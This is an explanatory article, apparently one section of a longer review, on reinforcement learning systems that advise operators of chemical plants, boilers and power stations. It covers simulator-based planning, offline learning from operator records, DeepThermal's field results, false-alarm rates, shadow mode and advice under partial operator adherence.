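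The comparison also doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the improvement. The researchers argue that an agent tries many values during training and learns what each one leads to, while supervised learning only fits the examples. But the agents also had the advantage of receiving the remaining mismatch after every adjustment, so they could correct it, whereas the supervised network made a single guess without using the simulator. The researchers didn't test the agents against a simulator adjusted by PID controllers, which would have been a fairer comparison because it also corrects itself.

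### From the estimate to a plan

Once the first agent has estimated the column's state, the second agent starts a simulation from that state and plans how to reach the purity the operator requested. Without such a system, operators typically calculate the final setpoints for the new purity and move each one there in a straight line. This is easy but ignores how the column behaves during the change. Kubosawa and colleagues report that in an earlier study of a change in production rate, an optimised transition took about half the time of a straight-line change and used about half the steam and other utilities.

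The plan contains both actions and a forecast of the sensor readings, and the third agent uses the difference between forecast and measurement to correct the actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plan sets the steam flow at 40% and predicts 72 °C at a middle stage of the column after twenty minutes, but rain cools the column and the thermometer shows 70 °C. The third agent might then raise the steam flow to 42% to bring the column back to the predicted path, without needing to identify the rain as the cause.

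Mitsui Chemicals' *スマート保安の取り組みについて* (2023), a presentation on the company's smart-safety projects, reports that in the 2020 financial year the system cut the time needed to increase production at the training plant by 40%. The presentation does not give the number of runs or the method of operation used for comparison.

Slides from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST, 2022) describe the system as guidance that gives operators the best action and the reasons for it, so that less experienced operators can run the plant well. But Kubosawa and colleagues don't say whether an operator or the software entered the corrected values during the water-spray test. The test therefore shows that the corrected plan worked on a real column, but not that operators can follow a plan that changes every few minutes or that they would notice a bad correction.

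An early version of the system, described in *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2019), put more emphasis on the reasons for its advice. A planner uses statements from the plant's manuals to work out which component to adjust, and an agent works out by how much. The operator receives the procedure, the reasoning and the relevant passages from the manuals, and decides whether to use the procedure. The researchers tested the agent on a simulated plant in which the pressure of the ethylene feed rose to 120% of normal. By changing one setpoint every minute, the agent brought the vaporiser's pressure back to normal within a few minutes, while ordinary PID control had not done so after half an hour. However, the researchers did the planner's reasoning by hand at that stage, and no operators judged the explanations.

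### The boiler in Osaka

A later version was used at a working plant. Mitsui Chemicals' *大規模ボイラープラントで AI による運転支援に成功* (2024), a joint press release with NEC, AIST and the software company Omega Simulation, describes the start-up of a large boiler at the company's Osaka factory. The boiler supplies the other plants there with steam and electricity, so they can't restart after maintenance until it is running. If the operators heat it too quickly, they can damage the equipment or endanger people. They get little practice at starting it, because it otherwise runs day and night.

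During the start-up, the system continuously updates the planned actions and the forecast of their effects. The operator can use the forecast to check that an action is safe before taking it. For the boiler, this would mean checking that the predicted pressure doesn't rise faster than permitted.

To calculate responses to sudden, unexpected disturbances quickly, the Osaka system adds model predictive control based on a "replica model", a neural network that imitates the simulator. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control using Neural ODE Replicas of Dynamic Simulators*, by Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, probably describes this technique. A neural ODE is a network that learns how fast each variable changes in a given state.

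Mitsui Chemicals says that operators following the system's guidance raised the boiler's pressure as well as a skilled operator did. The press release, from the organisations that developed the system, shows this in a graph without numbers on the axes. It leaves out how experienced these operators were and whether they rejected any advice. The result would be much stronger if the guided operators were beginners than if they were already experts.

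### Learning forecasts from plant data

Many plants don't have a good simulator, and building one takes a lot of work. An agent can instead learn forecasts directly from the plant's measurements. Reinforcement learning already has a method for this, because an agent that estimates its return is predicting a discounted sum of future rewards. The same method works if a sensor reading takes the place of the reward. The result is called a general value function:

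$$v(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c_1 + \gamma c_2 + \gamma^2 c_3 + \dots\right].$$

Here $c_k$ is the reading $k$ steps from now, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\pi$ is the policy that people or controllers are assumed to follow. The factor $1-\gamma$ turns the sum into a weighted average, so the forecast has the same unit as the sensor. With one-minute steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, the weighted readings lie 20 minutes ahead on average.

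Suppose an agent at a water works forecasts the pressure across a filter, which rises as the filter clogs. The current forecast is 50 kilopascals. A minute later, the sensor shows 58, and the forecast from the new state is 54. The agent combines the two into a target of 0.05 × 58 + 0.95 × 54 = 54.2. If it moves its old forecast a tenth of the way to the target, the forecast becomes 50.42. The agent can start correcting its forecast after one minute, even though the forecast extends much further ahead. A program that predicts the exact pressure 20 minutes from now has to wait 20 minutes before it can correct itself.

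This kind of learning can continue while the plant runs, which is useful when the raw water changes with the seasons or a pump wears out. However, a general value function gives an average over time, which can hide a short peak. If the operator needs to know whether the pressure will exceed a limit, a better signal equals 1 when the pressure is above the limit and 0 otherwise. The forecast is then the expected share of the coming period that the pressure will spend above the limit, again weighted towards the near future.

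The assumed policy can also mislead the operator. If operators always clean the filter when the pressure reaches 60, the agent learns to predict that the pressure will fall soon after. This forecast is correct as long as operators keep cleaning. But if an operator skips the cleaning because the forecast shows a fall, the pressure will keep rising. The display should therefore state the assumption, for example "if you clean the filter as usual".

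### Comparing acting with waiting

The operator usually needs to know what difference an action would make, so a useful display shows at least two forecasts, one for acting and one for waiting. With a simulator this takes little extra work, because the system just copies the estimated state and runs the simulation once for each option. The following example uses invented numbers for the methanol column, where the top product must stay above 99.5% purity.

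| Option | Lowest purity in the next two hours | Extra steam |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the reflux now | 99.8% | 200 kg |
| Wait 15 minutes, then raise it | 99.6% | 260 kg |
| Wait an hour, then raise it | 98.9% | 600 kg |
| Leave it unchanged | 97.5% | 0 kg |

The operator can see that they have time to wait 15 minutes for a laboratory result, but not an hour. They couldn't tell this from a plain suggestion to raise the reflux.

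The difference between two forecasts can be more reliable than either forecast alone. If the simulator overestimates purity by 0.2 points whatever the operator does, the difference between the options stays the same, although the actual purity in the second option might fall below the limit. An error in how strongly the simulated column responds to reflux is more serious because it affects only the options in which the reflux changes, so it distorts the comparison.

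Forecasts learned from plant data are less suited to this comparison. They would need a separate general value function for each option, and the records may contain few examples of waiting. Suppose operators waited in only 10% of the minutes when the pressure was high. The standard correction gives each such minute a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 when the agent learns about waiting. Three such minutes in a row multiply to a weight of 1,000, so a single unusual episode can dominate the forecast. If operators never waited, the records contain no information about the effects of waiting.

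### Warnings about the plant

An ordinary alarm goes off when a measurement crosses its limit, but a forecast can warn operators earlier. For example, an agent might predict that the product will fall below its required purity in 40 minutes, even though every reading is normal now.

The state estimate can also point to a cause, as when heat loss jumps on a dry day. Kubosawa and colleagues suggest switching to a different feed tank if the feed purity drops, before the change affects the product. But the agent can only explain a mismatch with the parameters it can adjust. If a valve leaks, the agent may change its estimate of heat loss until the temperatures match, and the operator would see a plausible but wrong cause.

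For this reason, the system should also monitor any mismatch that remains after the agent has adjusted the parameters. A persistent mismatch suggests a fault that none of the parameters can represent, just as a conflict that no listed fault can remove suggests an unlisted fault in the formaldehyde system. The operator would then receive a warning without a diagnosis, which is less convenient than a correct diagnosis but better than a wrong one.

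### Warnings about the operator

In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, the journal version of their study of the formaldehyde system, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) also tried to predict when an operator would fail. They used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person is always in one of several states that nobody can observe directly. The model has a probability for each change of state and for each observation in each state. It uses these probabilities and the observations so far to calculate how likely each state is.

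In a simplified example with invented numbers, an operator is either coping or failing, and the probability that the operator is failing starts at 10%. In each step, a coping operator starts failing with a probability of 2%, and a failing operator continues to fail with a probability of 95%. Before any new observation, the probability that the operator is failing is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 11.3%. The operator then opens several procedures in quick succession, which a failing operator is five times as likely to do as a coping one. This raises the probability to 39%, and if the same thing happens in the next step, it rises to 76%. The agent therefore warns only after a series of hurried minutes.

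The model has three hidden states and makes a prediction every second. Its data include process measurements, alarms and the participant's actions, such as how many procedures they opened and how often they switched to manual control. The researchers compared the states with the list of participants who had failed, for example because the plant shut down or the reactor overheated, and found that one state corresponded to failure. They report 95.8% accuracy in the scenario with the alarm overflow and say the model predicted failures well in advance.

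This figure is weak evidence of how the model would perform with new operators. Abbas and colleagues don't report testing the model on participants whose data they had kept out of its development, and the participants were students who knew little about process control. They also don't say whether accuracy means the share of seconds or the share of participants that the model predicted correctly. If only 10% of the seconds came from failing participants, a model that never predicted failure would be right for 90% of the seconds.

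The model may also be detecting the state of the plant more than the state of the operator. If the reactor is already getting hot, overheating is easy to predict whatever the operator is doing. The researchers could test this by comparing the model with a simple rule based on reactor temperature, or by training the model only on the participant's actions. If the simple rule did just as well, there would be no need to monitor the operator.

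When the model predicts a failure, the proposed system could recommend automating part of the recovery, which it would do only after the operator confirms. It could also inform a supervisor, though Abbas and colleagues note that disclosing an operator's state raises ethical questions. They left real-time tests of these interventions for later work. A false warning could distract an operator who is coping well or lead a supervisor to step in unnecessarily.

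### Warnings about the agent

The agent itself can also fail. According to the JST slides, the gap between a simulator and the real plant can never disappear entirely, so an agent trained on a simulator will sometimes face conditions it wasn't trained for. In those conditions, a neural network still produces a number that looks no different from a good one.

The supervised network on the methanol column shows how a system could detect this. Its estimate of feed purity was far too high on the real day. When the researchers entered the estimate into the simulator, the simulated column produced more top product than the real one. The flow meter reading was therefore evidence against the estimate, even without a laboratory sample. A system could run this check continuously and withhold its forecasts while the simulated and measured flows differ too much.

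The system could also track the third agent's corrections. If they keep getting larger, the plan no longer fits the column. Engineers can train several agents with different random starting points and compare their outputs. The agents tend to agree unless the state is unfamiliar, but they can all be wrong in the same way if they learned from the same faulty simulator. None of these checks would catch the steam-meter error, because the simulator matches the readings.

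The warning has to come early enough for the operator to take over. If the agent has been managing a transition for an hour, the operator needs time to find out what the column is doing. The agent should therefore warn that the forecast has become unreliable when the results of its checks begin to worsen, and show the last forecast that passed them. Warning earlier will also produce more false alarms.

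### How many warnings are real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false warnings if faults are rare. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 ten-minute windows. The detector gives a warning in 95% of the windows with a fault and in 1% of those without. Out of 100,000 windows, 100 contain a fault and the detector finds 95 of them. It also gives 999 false warnings in the other 99,900 windows. The share of real warnings is

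$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\%.$$

In a month of continuous operation, the operators would receive about 47 warnings, of which four would be real. An operator who dismissed every warning would be right ten times out of eleven, and so would have good reason to stop checking them. Operators could end up silencing the detector, as an operator at Toledo silenced two high-level alarms.

The warnings may still be worth checking. If a check costs $100 of the operator's time and a real warning prevents a loss of $10,000, the expected benefit of a check is about $870. The check pays off whenever the loss is more than about 12 times its cost. Telling operators that roughly one warning in eleven is real would help them expect false ones and not conclude that the detector is broken. The display should also present these warnings as things to check, with a lower priority than alarms that require immediate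 action.

A single detector gives less than one false warning per twelve-hour shift, which adds little to the alarm load. But a plant might have 50 detectors on different equipment, which at the same rate would give about 36 false warnings per shift. During a start-up or a large disturbance, readings look unusual everywhere, and each detector's chance of giving a false warning in a ten-minute period might rise from 1% to 20%. The 50 detectors would then give ten false warnings in ten minutes, about as many alarms as one person can handle, when the operator is busiest with other work.

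Engineers can make a detector stricter. If it then gave false warnings in only 0.1% of windows but missed 20% of the faults instead of 5%, 44% of its warnings would be real. Engineers can also require a positive result in two consecutive windows. If the errors were independent, this would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and make about 90% of the warnings real, but it would delay warnings by ten minutes and miss slightly more faults. In practice the errors are often not independent, because a drifting thermometer that causes a false result in one window will probably cause another in the next. A second sensor or a laboratory sample is then better evidence than another reading from the same thermometer.

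## How does an agent learn without experimenting on the plant?

At the start of training, a reinforcement learning agent picks actions almost at random. On a real methanol column, it would repeatedly spoil product and trip the safety instrumented system, because it has to reach bad states to learn how bad they are. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, found that researchers rarely train agents on real equipment, and then mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management.

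Learning on the plant would also take too long. In *SMPL* (2022), a collection of simulated manufacturing processes for comparing control methods, agents that learned by trial and error trained for 2 million steps. At five minutes per step, that training would take 19 years on a real column. Engineers therefore train agents on a simulator or on records of past operation, and may run them alongside the existing controller before giving them any authority.

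### Training on a simulator with varied conditions

A simulator can run through years of operation in hours, and nothing breaks when the agent makes a mistake. But the simulated plant responds to actions a little differently from the real one. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, gives two reasons. The simulator may be wrong from the start, or the real equipment may change while the simulator stays the same. On a column, for example, deposits in the reboiler gradually reduce the heat it transfers.

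Training can widen the gap between how well the agent performs in the simulator and how well it performs on the plant, because the agent optimises for the simulator, including its errors. If the simulated reboiler responds to steam immediately, the agent may learn to make large, rapid changes. On a real column, where the response takes several minutes, the same changes would cause overshoot.

A common remedy is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training. Before each training run $i$, the program draws a new set of parameters:

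$$\rho_i \sim P(\mathcal{P})$$

Here $\rho_i$ might contain the heat loss, the delay of the steam supply and the noise in the thermometers, and $P(\mathcal{P})$ is the distribution that the engineers chose for them. The aim, according to *Injection Optimization at Particle Accelerators via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is for the real system to look to the agent like one more sample from this distribution. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) showed that this can work for a robot arm that pushes an object to a target. They trained the controller only in simulation, and it did about as well on the real robot as in simulation.

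Suppose the steam delay varies between one and six minutes. A policy that receives only the current temperatures has to use actions that are tolerable at every delay. If it also receives recent measurements and actions, it can do better, because the column's response to the last steam change reveals the delay. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) formalises this idea. The agent controls one of many possible systems without information about which one it is, so the best policy depends on past measurements and actions.

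The engineers still have to choose the ranges. Ranges that are too narrow may exclude the real column, while ranges that are too wide may make the advice overly cautious. Varying the parameters also can't add what the simulator lacks. If its equations leave out foaming, the agent will never encounter foam in training, whatever the heat loss or delay.

Engineers can also fit the simulator to plant data, as Kubosawa and colleagues' first agent does continuously for the methanol column, but some error will remain. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) discusses a real system whose calibrated simulator was off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over two days. These are errors in the totals, where overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, so the error at any one moment could be larger.

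### Learning from operators' records

Most plants store their measurements and the operators' actions in a database called a historian. Offline reinforcement learning uses these records to learn a policy without trying any actions on the plant. Each record contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state.

The agent can learn to do more than imitate the average operator. Suppose one operator brings the column to the right temperature quickly but then wastes steam, while another starts slowly but then uses less steam. If both runs pass through a similar state, the agent can combine the first operator's start with the second's finish. Kubosawa and colleagues describe this as reconnecting fragments of recorded operations, and they note that an agent can't learn operations that are absent from the data. In their simulator tests, the agent that learned offline performed worse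 than the one that learned by interacting with the simulator.

The main difficulty is that the Bellman equation also requires values for actions no operator has taken. This worsens the overestimation described for TD3, because an offline agent can't try the overrated actions and find out that they are worse than expected.

Conservative Q-learning, one of the methods that Bloor and colleagues explain, lowers the estimates for actions that are missing from the records. It adds a penalty to the usual training error. Written for rewards instead of costs, the penalty for one record is

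$$\alpha\left[\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_{\text{rec}})\right],$$

where $a_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded action and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the agent should be. The logarithm is close to the highest Q-value among all the actions, so the penalty is large if some other action looks much better than the recorded one. For example, if the recorded action has a Q-value of −5 and an untried action −2, the bracket equals about 3.05. Lowering the estimate for the untried action to −8 reduces the bracket to 0.05. The price of this caution is that the agent may also reject an untried action that really is better.

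*Implementation of reinforcement learning for enhanced pressure control* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained with a conservative penalty on the logs of several operators at a 190,000-barrel crude oil unit. The agent controls the pressure in closed loop. Operators spent 84% less time intervening, and cumulative pressure error fell by 12.8%. This is good evidence that operators' logs can contain enough information to train a useful agent, at least for a narrow task.

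*HOFLON* (2025) presents a method for start-ups and product changes, which plants often leave to a few experienced operators. The method learns which combinations of states and actions lie within past experience, and how much reward to expect from each. During operation, it searches for the action with the highest expected reward and penalises departures from past experience. In tests on a reactor start-up and a grade change on a paper machine, its average result was better than the best run in the historical data.

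Testing a policy on records alone is hard. The standard method reweights the recorded results, as in the forecasts of what happens if the operator waits. But Bloor and colleagues point out that most industrial controllers always respond to the same state in the same way. If the new policy would have acted differently, the recorded run gets a weight of zero and provides no information about that policy.

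### DeepThermal's decision problem

DeepThermal (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) is the best-documented advisory system trained on operators' records. It advises operators at coal-fired power stations on how to burn coal more efficiently. A station grinds the coal to powder and blows it into the furnace with air, and the heat turns water into steam for the turbine. The air enters at 20 to 48 points, and efficient combustion depends on 70 to 100 control variables, including valve and damper settings.

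The researchers used one to two years of records from each generating unit and left out older data because the equipment had changed. After they merged related sensors and controls, each record had about 100 to 170 state values and 30 to 50 actions. With one record every 20 to 30 seconds, a unit typically provided 1 to 2 million records.

The agent has to maximise its expected return while keeping an expected cost below a limit $l$:

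$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le l$$

The reward $r_t$ is 0.8 times the combustion efficiency plus 0.2 times a term for reducing nitrogen oxide emissions. Zhan and colleagues chose 0.8 because many stations care most about efficiency. A one-unit gain in efficiency offsets a four-unit loss in the emissions term, so the actual trade-off depends on how the designers scale the two. The cost $c_t$ is a sum of penalties, weighted by experts, for violating limits on quantities such as load, furnace pressure and temperature.

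DeepThermal estimates the reward and the cost separately. As in TD3, training uses the lower of two critics' estimates of the return. A single further critic, $Q_c$, estimates the future cost. Taking the lower of two cost estimates would be a mistake, because it would make actions look safer than they are. Training then looks for actions with a high value of

$$Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\,(Q_c(s,a) - l),$$

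and it adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ along the way. Suppose the limit is 5. One setting of the air valves has an expected return of 20 and a cost of 8, and another has a return of 17 and a cost of 5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first scores 18.5 and wins. But its cost exceeds the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ is above 1, the second setting scores higher. The designers don't have to guess the right penalty in advance.

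However, this keeps the cost within the limit only on average. A policy with a cost of 50 in one run out of ten and none in the other nine still meets a limit of 5. Su and colleagues therefore call constraints handled this way soft. Adding the penalties together has a similar weakness, since fewer temperature violations can make up for more pressure violations. The critic can steer the agent towards safer advice, but the station still needs its operators and protective systems.

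### The learned simulator and its filters

The records mostly show what operators usually do, so Zhan and colleagues wanted more data on other actions. They considered an accurate physical simulator of the furnace impossible to build because sensors can't capture everything at such high temperatures, so they trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next state, the reward and the cost. This kind of network carries information forward from earlier time steps. Its parts are arranged in the order of the plant, so the output for coal grinding feeds into the part for burning, which feeds into the part for steam.

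Zhan and colleagues report a smaller prediction error for their method than for four standard ones. They list a root-mean-square error of 0.00065 and a mean absolute error of 0.00155, but the root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the mean absolute error of the same predictions. The 0.00065 is probably the mean squared error. Taking the square root wouldn't change the ranking of the methods.

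During training, the program starts from a recorded state and uses the network to simulate what the agent's actions would do over the next steps. Two filters then deal with simulated data that could mislead the agent.

One filter discards simulated steps whose predictions are unreliable. It adds small random changes to the state and action several times and measures how much the prediction varies. A step fails if, for example, a tiny change in one damper leads to very different predicted temperatures. The threshold for acceptable variation comes from the same measurement on the real records.

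The other filter looks for unfamiliar combinations of state and action. A second network, a variational autoencoder, estimates how common each combination is in the records. The program keeps the full reward for common combinations and reduces it for rare ones:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r}{1 + \kappa\,(l_p - p)}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated density of the combination, $l_p$ is the threshold below which it counts as rare, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\kappa = 5$ and a density 0.2 below the threshold, the reward is halved. The formula requires positive rewards, because dividing a negative reward would bring it closer to zero and make the unfamiliar action look better.

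Unfamiliar actions therefore remain possible if the simulator is stable for them and predicts a large enough benefit. This is less restrictive than rejecting every action that operators haven't tried. But a network can be stable and still wrong, in which case the first filter has no effect.

The thresholds are also difficult to choose. In tests on simulated walking robots, the best values differed between datasets, and a power station can't try out several versions on its furnace. The method had the highest score on two of the six robot datasets and was close to the best on most of the others.

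### What the power stations measured

Four Chinese stations had installed DeepThermal by the time of the paper. For each control, the screen shows the current value above the recommended one. Red marks a large deviation from the recommendation and yellow a medium one. Operators use the recommendations as a reference and make the changes themselves.

Zhan and colleagues report individual tests at two of the stations. The Langfang tests took place in July 2020, so all these results are several years old.

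| Station | Load | Largest gain in combustion efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 0.51 |

Zhan and colleagues write these gains as percentages, but they are percentage points. At 200 MW, for example, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%. If everything else stayed the same, the station would need about 0.7% less coal for the same output. The researchers estimate that a gain of half a percentage point saves a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

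The gain in each test is the largest increase in efficiency above its starting value over the following hour or so. Zhan and colleagues report no control condition, such as a similar hour without advice, but the highest value in an hour will usually be above the starting value even if nothing has improved. If efficiency fluctuated randomly around a constant average with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 60 independent readings would be about 0.46 points above the average. Readings a minute apart are not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still account for part of the gain.

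Other measurements also improved, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In the 200 MW test, the exhaust gas cooled from 136.7 to 128.1 °C, so less heat escaped through the chimney, and nitrogen oxides fell by about 8%. In the 300 MW test, the carbon left in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. But a change in the coal could have similar effects, and so could operators paying closer attention because they were taking part in a test.

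An A/B test, which compares the new controller with the old one under similar conditions, would be more convincing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live tests of this kind from 2022, in which agents controlled the cooling of two commercial buildings and cut energy use by 9% and 13%. A power station could test an agent's advice by switching the display on and off in random order at the same load and comparing average efficiency.

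### What the records leave out

The historian stores what operators did but not why. To train an agent offline, Kubosawa and colleagues treat each recorded action as if it had been "coincidentally sampled" from the agent's own policy, which lets them use the same training program with recorded data. But some of the operators' reasons for acting also affect the outcome.

For example, suppose wet coal arrives on half of all days. Efficiency is normally 93% with dry coal and 91% with wet coal, and extra air raises it by 0.3 points in both cases. Operators add extra air on 80% of the wet days and 20% of the dry days. If the records don't include moisture, they show the following averages:

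| | Share of wet days | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Extra air | 80% | 91.7% |
| Normal air | 20% | 92.6% |

Extra air raises efficiency by 0.3 points, but in these records it appears to lower efficiency by 0.9. An agent trained on them would advise against adding air. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the averages would stay the same.

DeepThermal reduces this risk because the coal's chemical properties are part of the state, and operators can enter them by hand. But an operator may also act on an unusual noise or a phone call from a maintenance crew. Records from several people add another problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) notes that historians mix different operators and controller settings. If the most skilled operator prefers a high reflux and also sends someone to check the pumps early, the agent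 may attribute the good results to the reflux.

The records change once operators start to follow the advice. DeepThermal's designers intend to retrain it every few months on new data to keep up with equipment wear. Suppose operators used to choose a certain air setting in 30,000 of 100,000 records of similar situations. If the agent recommends something else and they follow it 95% of the time, at most 5,000 of the next 100,000 records will show the old setting. Those cases will also be unusual, because operators tend to depart from advice when they have information that the agent lacks. If wear later makes the old setting the better one, the agent will have little evidence to learn this from.

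The density filter can reinforce the problem. It treats common combinations as familiar, and the agent's own suggestions become common once operators follow them. An action the filter once penalised as rare then counts as well supported, even if it has turned out no better than the alternatives. The new records are still valuable because they show what happened after the agent's suggestions, so they can correct a Q-value that was too high.

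The plant can limit both problems by storing each suggestion with the operator's action and a short reason for any departure from the suggestion. Where two settings are equally safe, the system could sometimes choose at random which one to suggest. That choice would not depend on the coal's moisture or the operator's skill, so the difference in results would show the effect of the setting. Engineers would have to restrict this to small differences between settings during calm operation, or it would become the kind of experiment that offline learning was meant to avoid.

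### Running in the shadow of the existing controller

Shadow mode usually means that an agent receives live measurements and calculates actions, but the software only logs those actions. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes using shadow mode after tests in simulation and on separate hardware. Operators can then compare the agent's decisions with the existing controller's at no risk to the plant.

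Such a comparison can reveal erratic outputs or actions that an experienced operator would reject. It can't show that the agent is better, because the plant never carries out the agent's actions.

Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, use the term for a method that gives the agent some control during training. At each step, the agent and an existing controller, which they call the baseline, both propose an action. The combined policy then carries out one of them. The simpler of their two rules compares the Q-values:

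$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{agent}} & \text{if } Q(s,a_{\text{agent}}) > Q(s,a_{\text{baseline}}) \\ a_{\text{baseline}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the agent proposes 42% steam and the controller 40%. If the agent's action has a Q-value of −4.2 and the controller's has −4.5, the column gets 42%. If the agent's action has a Q-value of −4.8 instead, the column gets 40%. The agent learns from the result in both cases, and its actions can be used in more states as it improves.

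With the other rule, the agent outputs a number between 0 and 1 along with its action. If the number is above a threshold, the combined policy uses the agent's action. The agent learns when to raise this number the same way it learns everything else, through the reward.

Gassert and Althoff tested both rules in a simple simulation where a point has to reach a goal on a square field. The baseline moves straight towards the goal and gets stuck if an obstacle is in the way. An agent without the baseline failed to learn the task. The combined policy learned to let the agent steer around the obstacle and then return control to the baseline. The baseline chose the action in over 90% of the steps. Under the rule that uses the additional number, with a reward only at the goal, the agent at first learned to leave everything to the baseline. They solved this by penalizing the agent for proposing actions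 far from the baseline's.

The Q-value rule has a drawback for a real plant because the Q-values start out random, which gives the agent more control early in training, when it is least competent. This is harmless when the agent is moving a point on a square field, but it could damage a column. Engineers would at least have to train the agent offline first and restrict its actions to a safe range.

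The same comparison could be useful in advisory mode. Gassert and Althoff note that the baseline can be a human operator. The system could compare the Q-values of the agent's action and the operator's current setting, and suggest the agent's action only if its Q-value is higher by a certain margin. Operators would see fewer suggestions, and a wrong Q-value would lead to bad advice instead of a bad action.

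### Newer deployments

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese producer of synthetic rubber, used advisory mode as a step between simulator and closed-loop control. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 account produced with support from the supplier, Yokogawa, operators at one distillation column had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. The team trained an agent on a simulator built from plant data, and engineers reviewed its behaviour. Operators then spent six months checking its suggestions and typing the ones they accepted into the control system. The account gives results only for the closed-loop operation that followed, so it doesn't show how many suggestions the operators rejected or why.

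At a working plant run by Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical company, a display gives operators recommendations for a distillation process from models trained on more than a million simulations. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* (2026) reports that daily steam use was 6% lower on average after the company introduced the display in late 2024. The result covers a much longer period than DeepThermal's tests but, like them, it is a before-and-after comparison. The models predict the plant's behaviour and don't use reinforcement learning, so the result supports advising operators more than it supports using reinforcement learning to produce the advice.

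The closest recent case with reinforcement learning comes from drilling rigs. *Novel machine learning agent adds predictive capability to automated generator controls* (Whitfield, 2026) describes an agent that the drilling company Patterson-UTI trained on data from more than 100 rigs. It advises crews on how many generators to run, which depends on how much power the rig will need next. In field trials, about as many generators ran as under the earlier rule-based system, but they shut down less often. Crews also dismissed fewer suggestions. The agent's suggestions may have been better, or only closer to what the crews would have done anyway.

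## What should an agent suggest if the operator may not follow it?

The agents described so far learn as if the plant will carry out every action they choose. In advisory mode, the operator can refuse any suggestion. A plan that is optimal if followed in full can turn out badly if the operator follows only part of it.

### A plan that the operator may abandon halfway

Suppose a distillation column is running steadily, and operators normally hold the feed constant, which earns 5 units of money. Raising the feed increases output but takes the column close to its limits. This earns 10 if the operator then lowers the feed in time. But near the limits, operators habitually leave the feed alone and add cooling, which in this invented example trips the plant and costs 20.

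An agent that takes obedience for granted will suggest pushing and then backing off, because 10 is more than 5. Now let $\theta$ be the adherence, the probability that the operator follows a suggestion. Once the operator has pushed, the column is worth

$$10\theta - 20(1-\theta) = 30\theta - 20.$$

Pushing is better than holding only if this is more than 5, so $\theta$ must exceed 5/6, or about 83%.

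An operator who refuses the suggestion to push holds instead and earns 5. At 70% adherence, suggesting a push is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2. Suggesting "hold" is worth 5 at any adherence rate, because operators would hold anyway.

| Adherence | Value of the column after a push | Value of suggesting "push" | Value of suggesting "hold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −20 | 5 | 5 |
| 40% | −8 | −0.2 | 5 |
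| 70% | 1 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 90% | 7 | 6.8 | 5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 5 |

If the agent always suggests pushing, the result gets worse as adherence rises from zero to about 40%. In that range, operators follow the advice often enough to bring the column near its limits, but not often enough to bring it back from them.

The threshold also depends on the penalty for a trip. If the penalty were 200 instead of 20, pushing would be the better suggestion only if adherence exceeded 98%.

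### Including the operator's habits in the calculation

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, turned this problem into a general method. They assume that the operator has a habitual policy, $\pi_{\text{hab}}$, which engineers could estimate from the plant's records. The agent has a suggestion policy, $\pi_{\text{sug}}$. What actually happens on the plant is a mixture of the two:

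$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\,\pi_{\text{sug}} + (1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{hab}}$$

The agent should find the suggestions that give the highest expected return when the operator follows some of them and not others. If every suggestion were followed, this policy may perform worse than one designed for an operator who always complies.

The problem sounds harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, but it reduces to it. The trick is to treat the suggestion itself as the action. Suggesting action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the reward and the next state that $a$ would produce with weight $\theta$, and to those of the habitual action $h$ with weight $1-\theta$:

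$$r'(s,a) = \theta\,r(s,a) + (1-\theta)\,r(s,h)$$

$$P'(s' \mid s,a) = \theta\,P(s' \mid s,a) + (1-\theta)\,P(s' \mid s,h)$$

Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. With these two replacements, the program can solve the problem using standard methods for ordinary decision processes.

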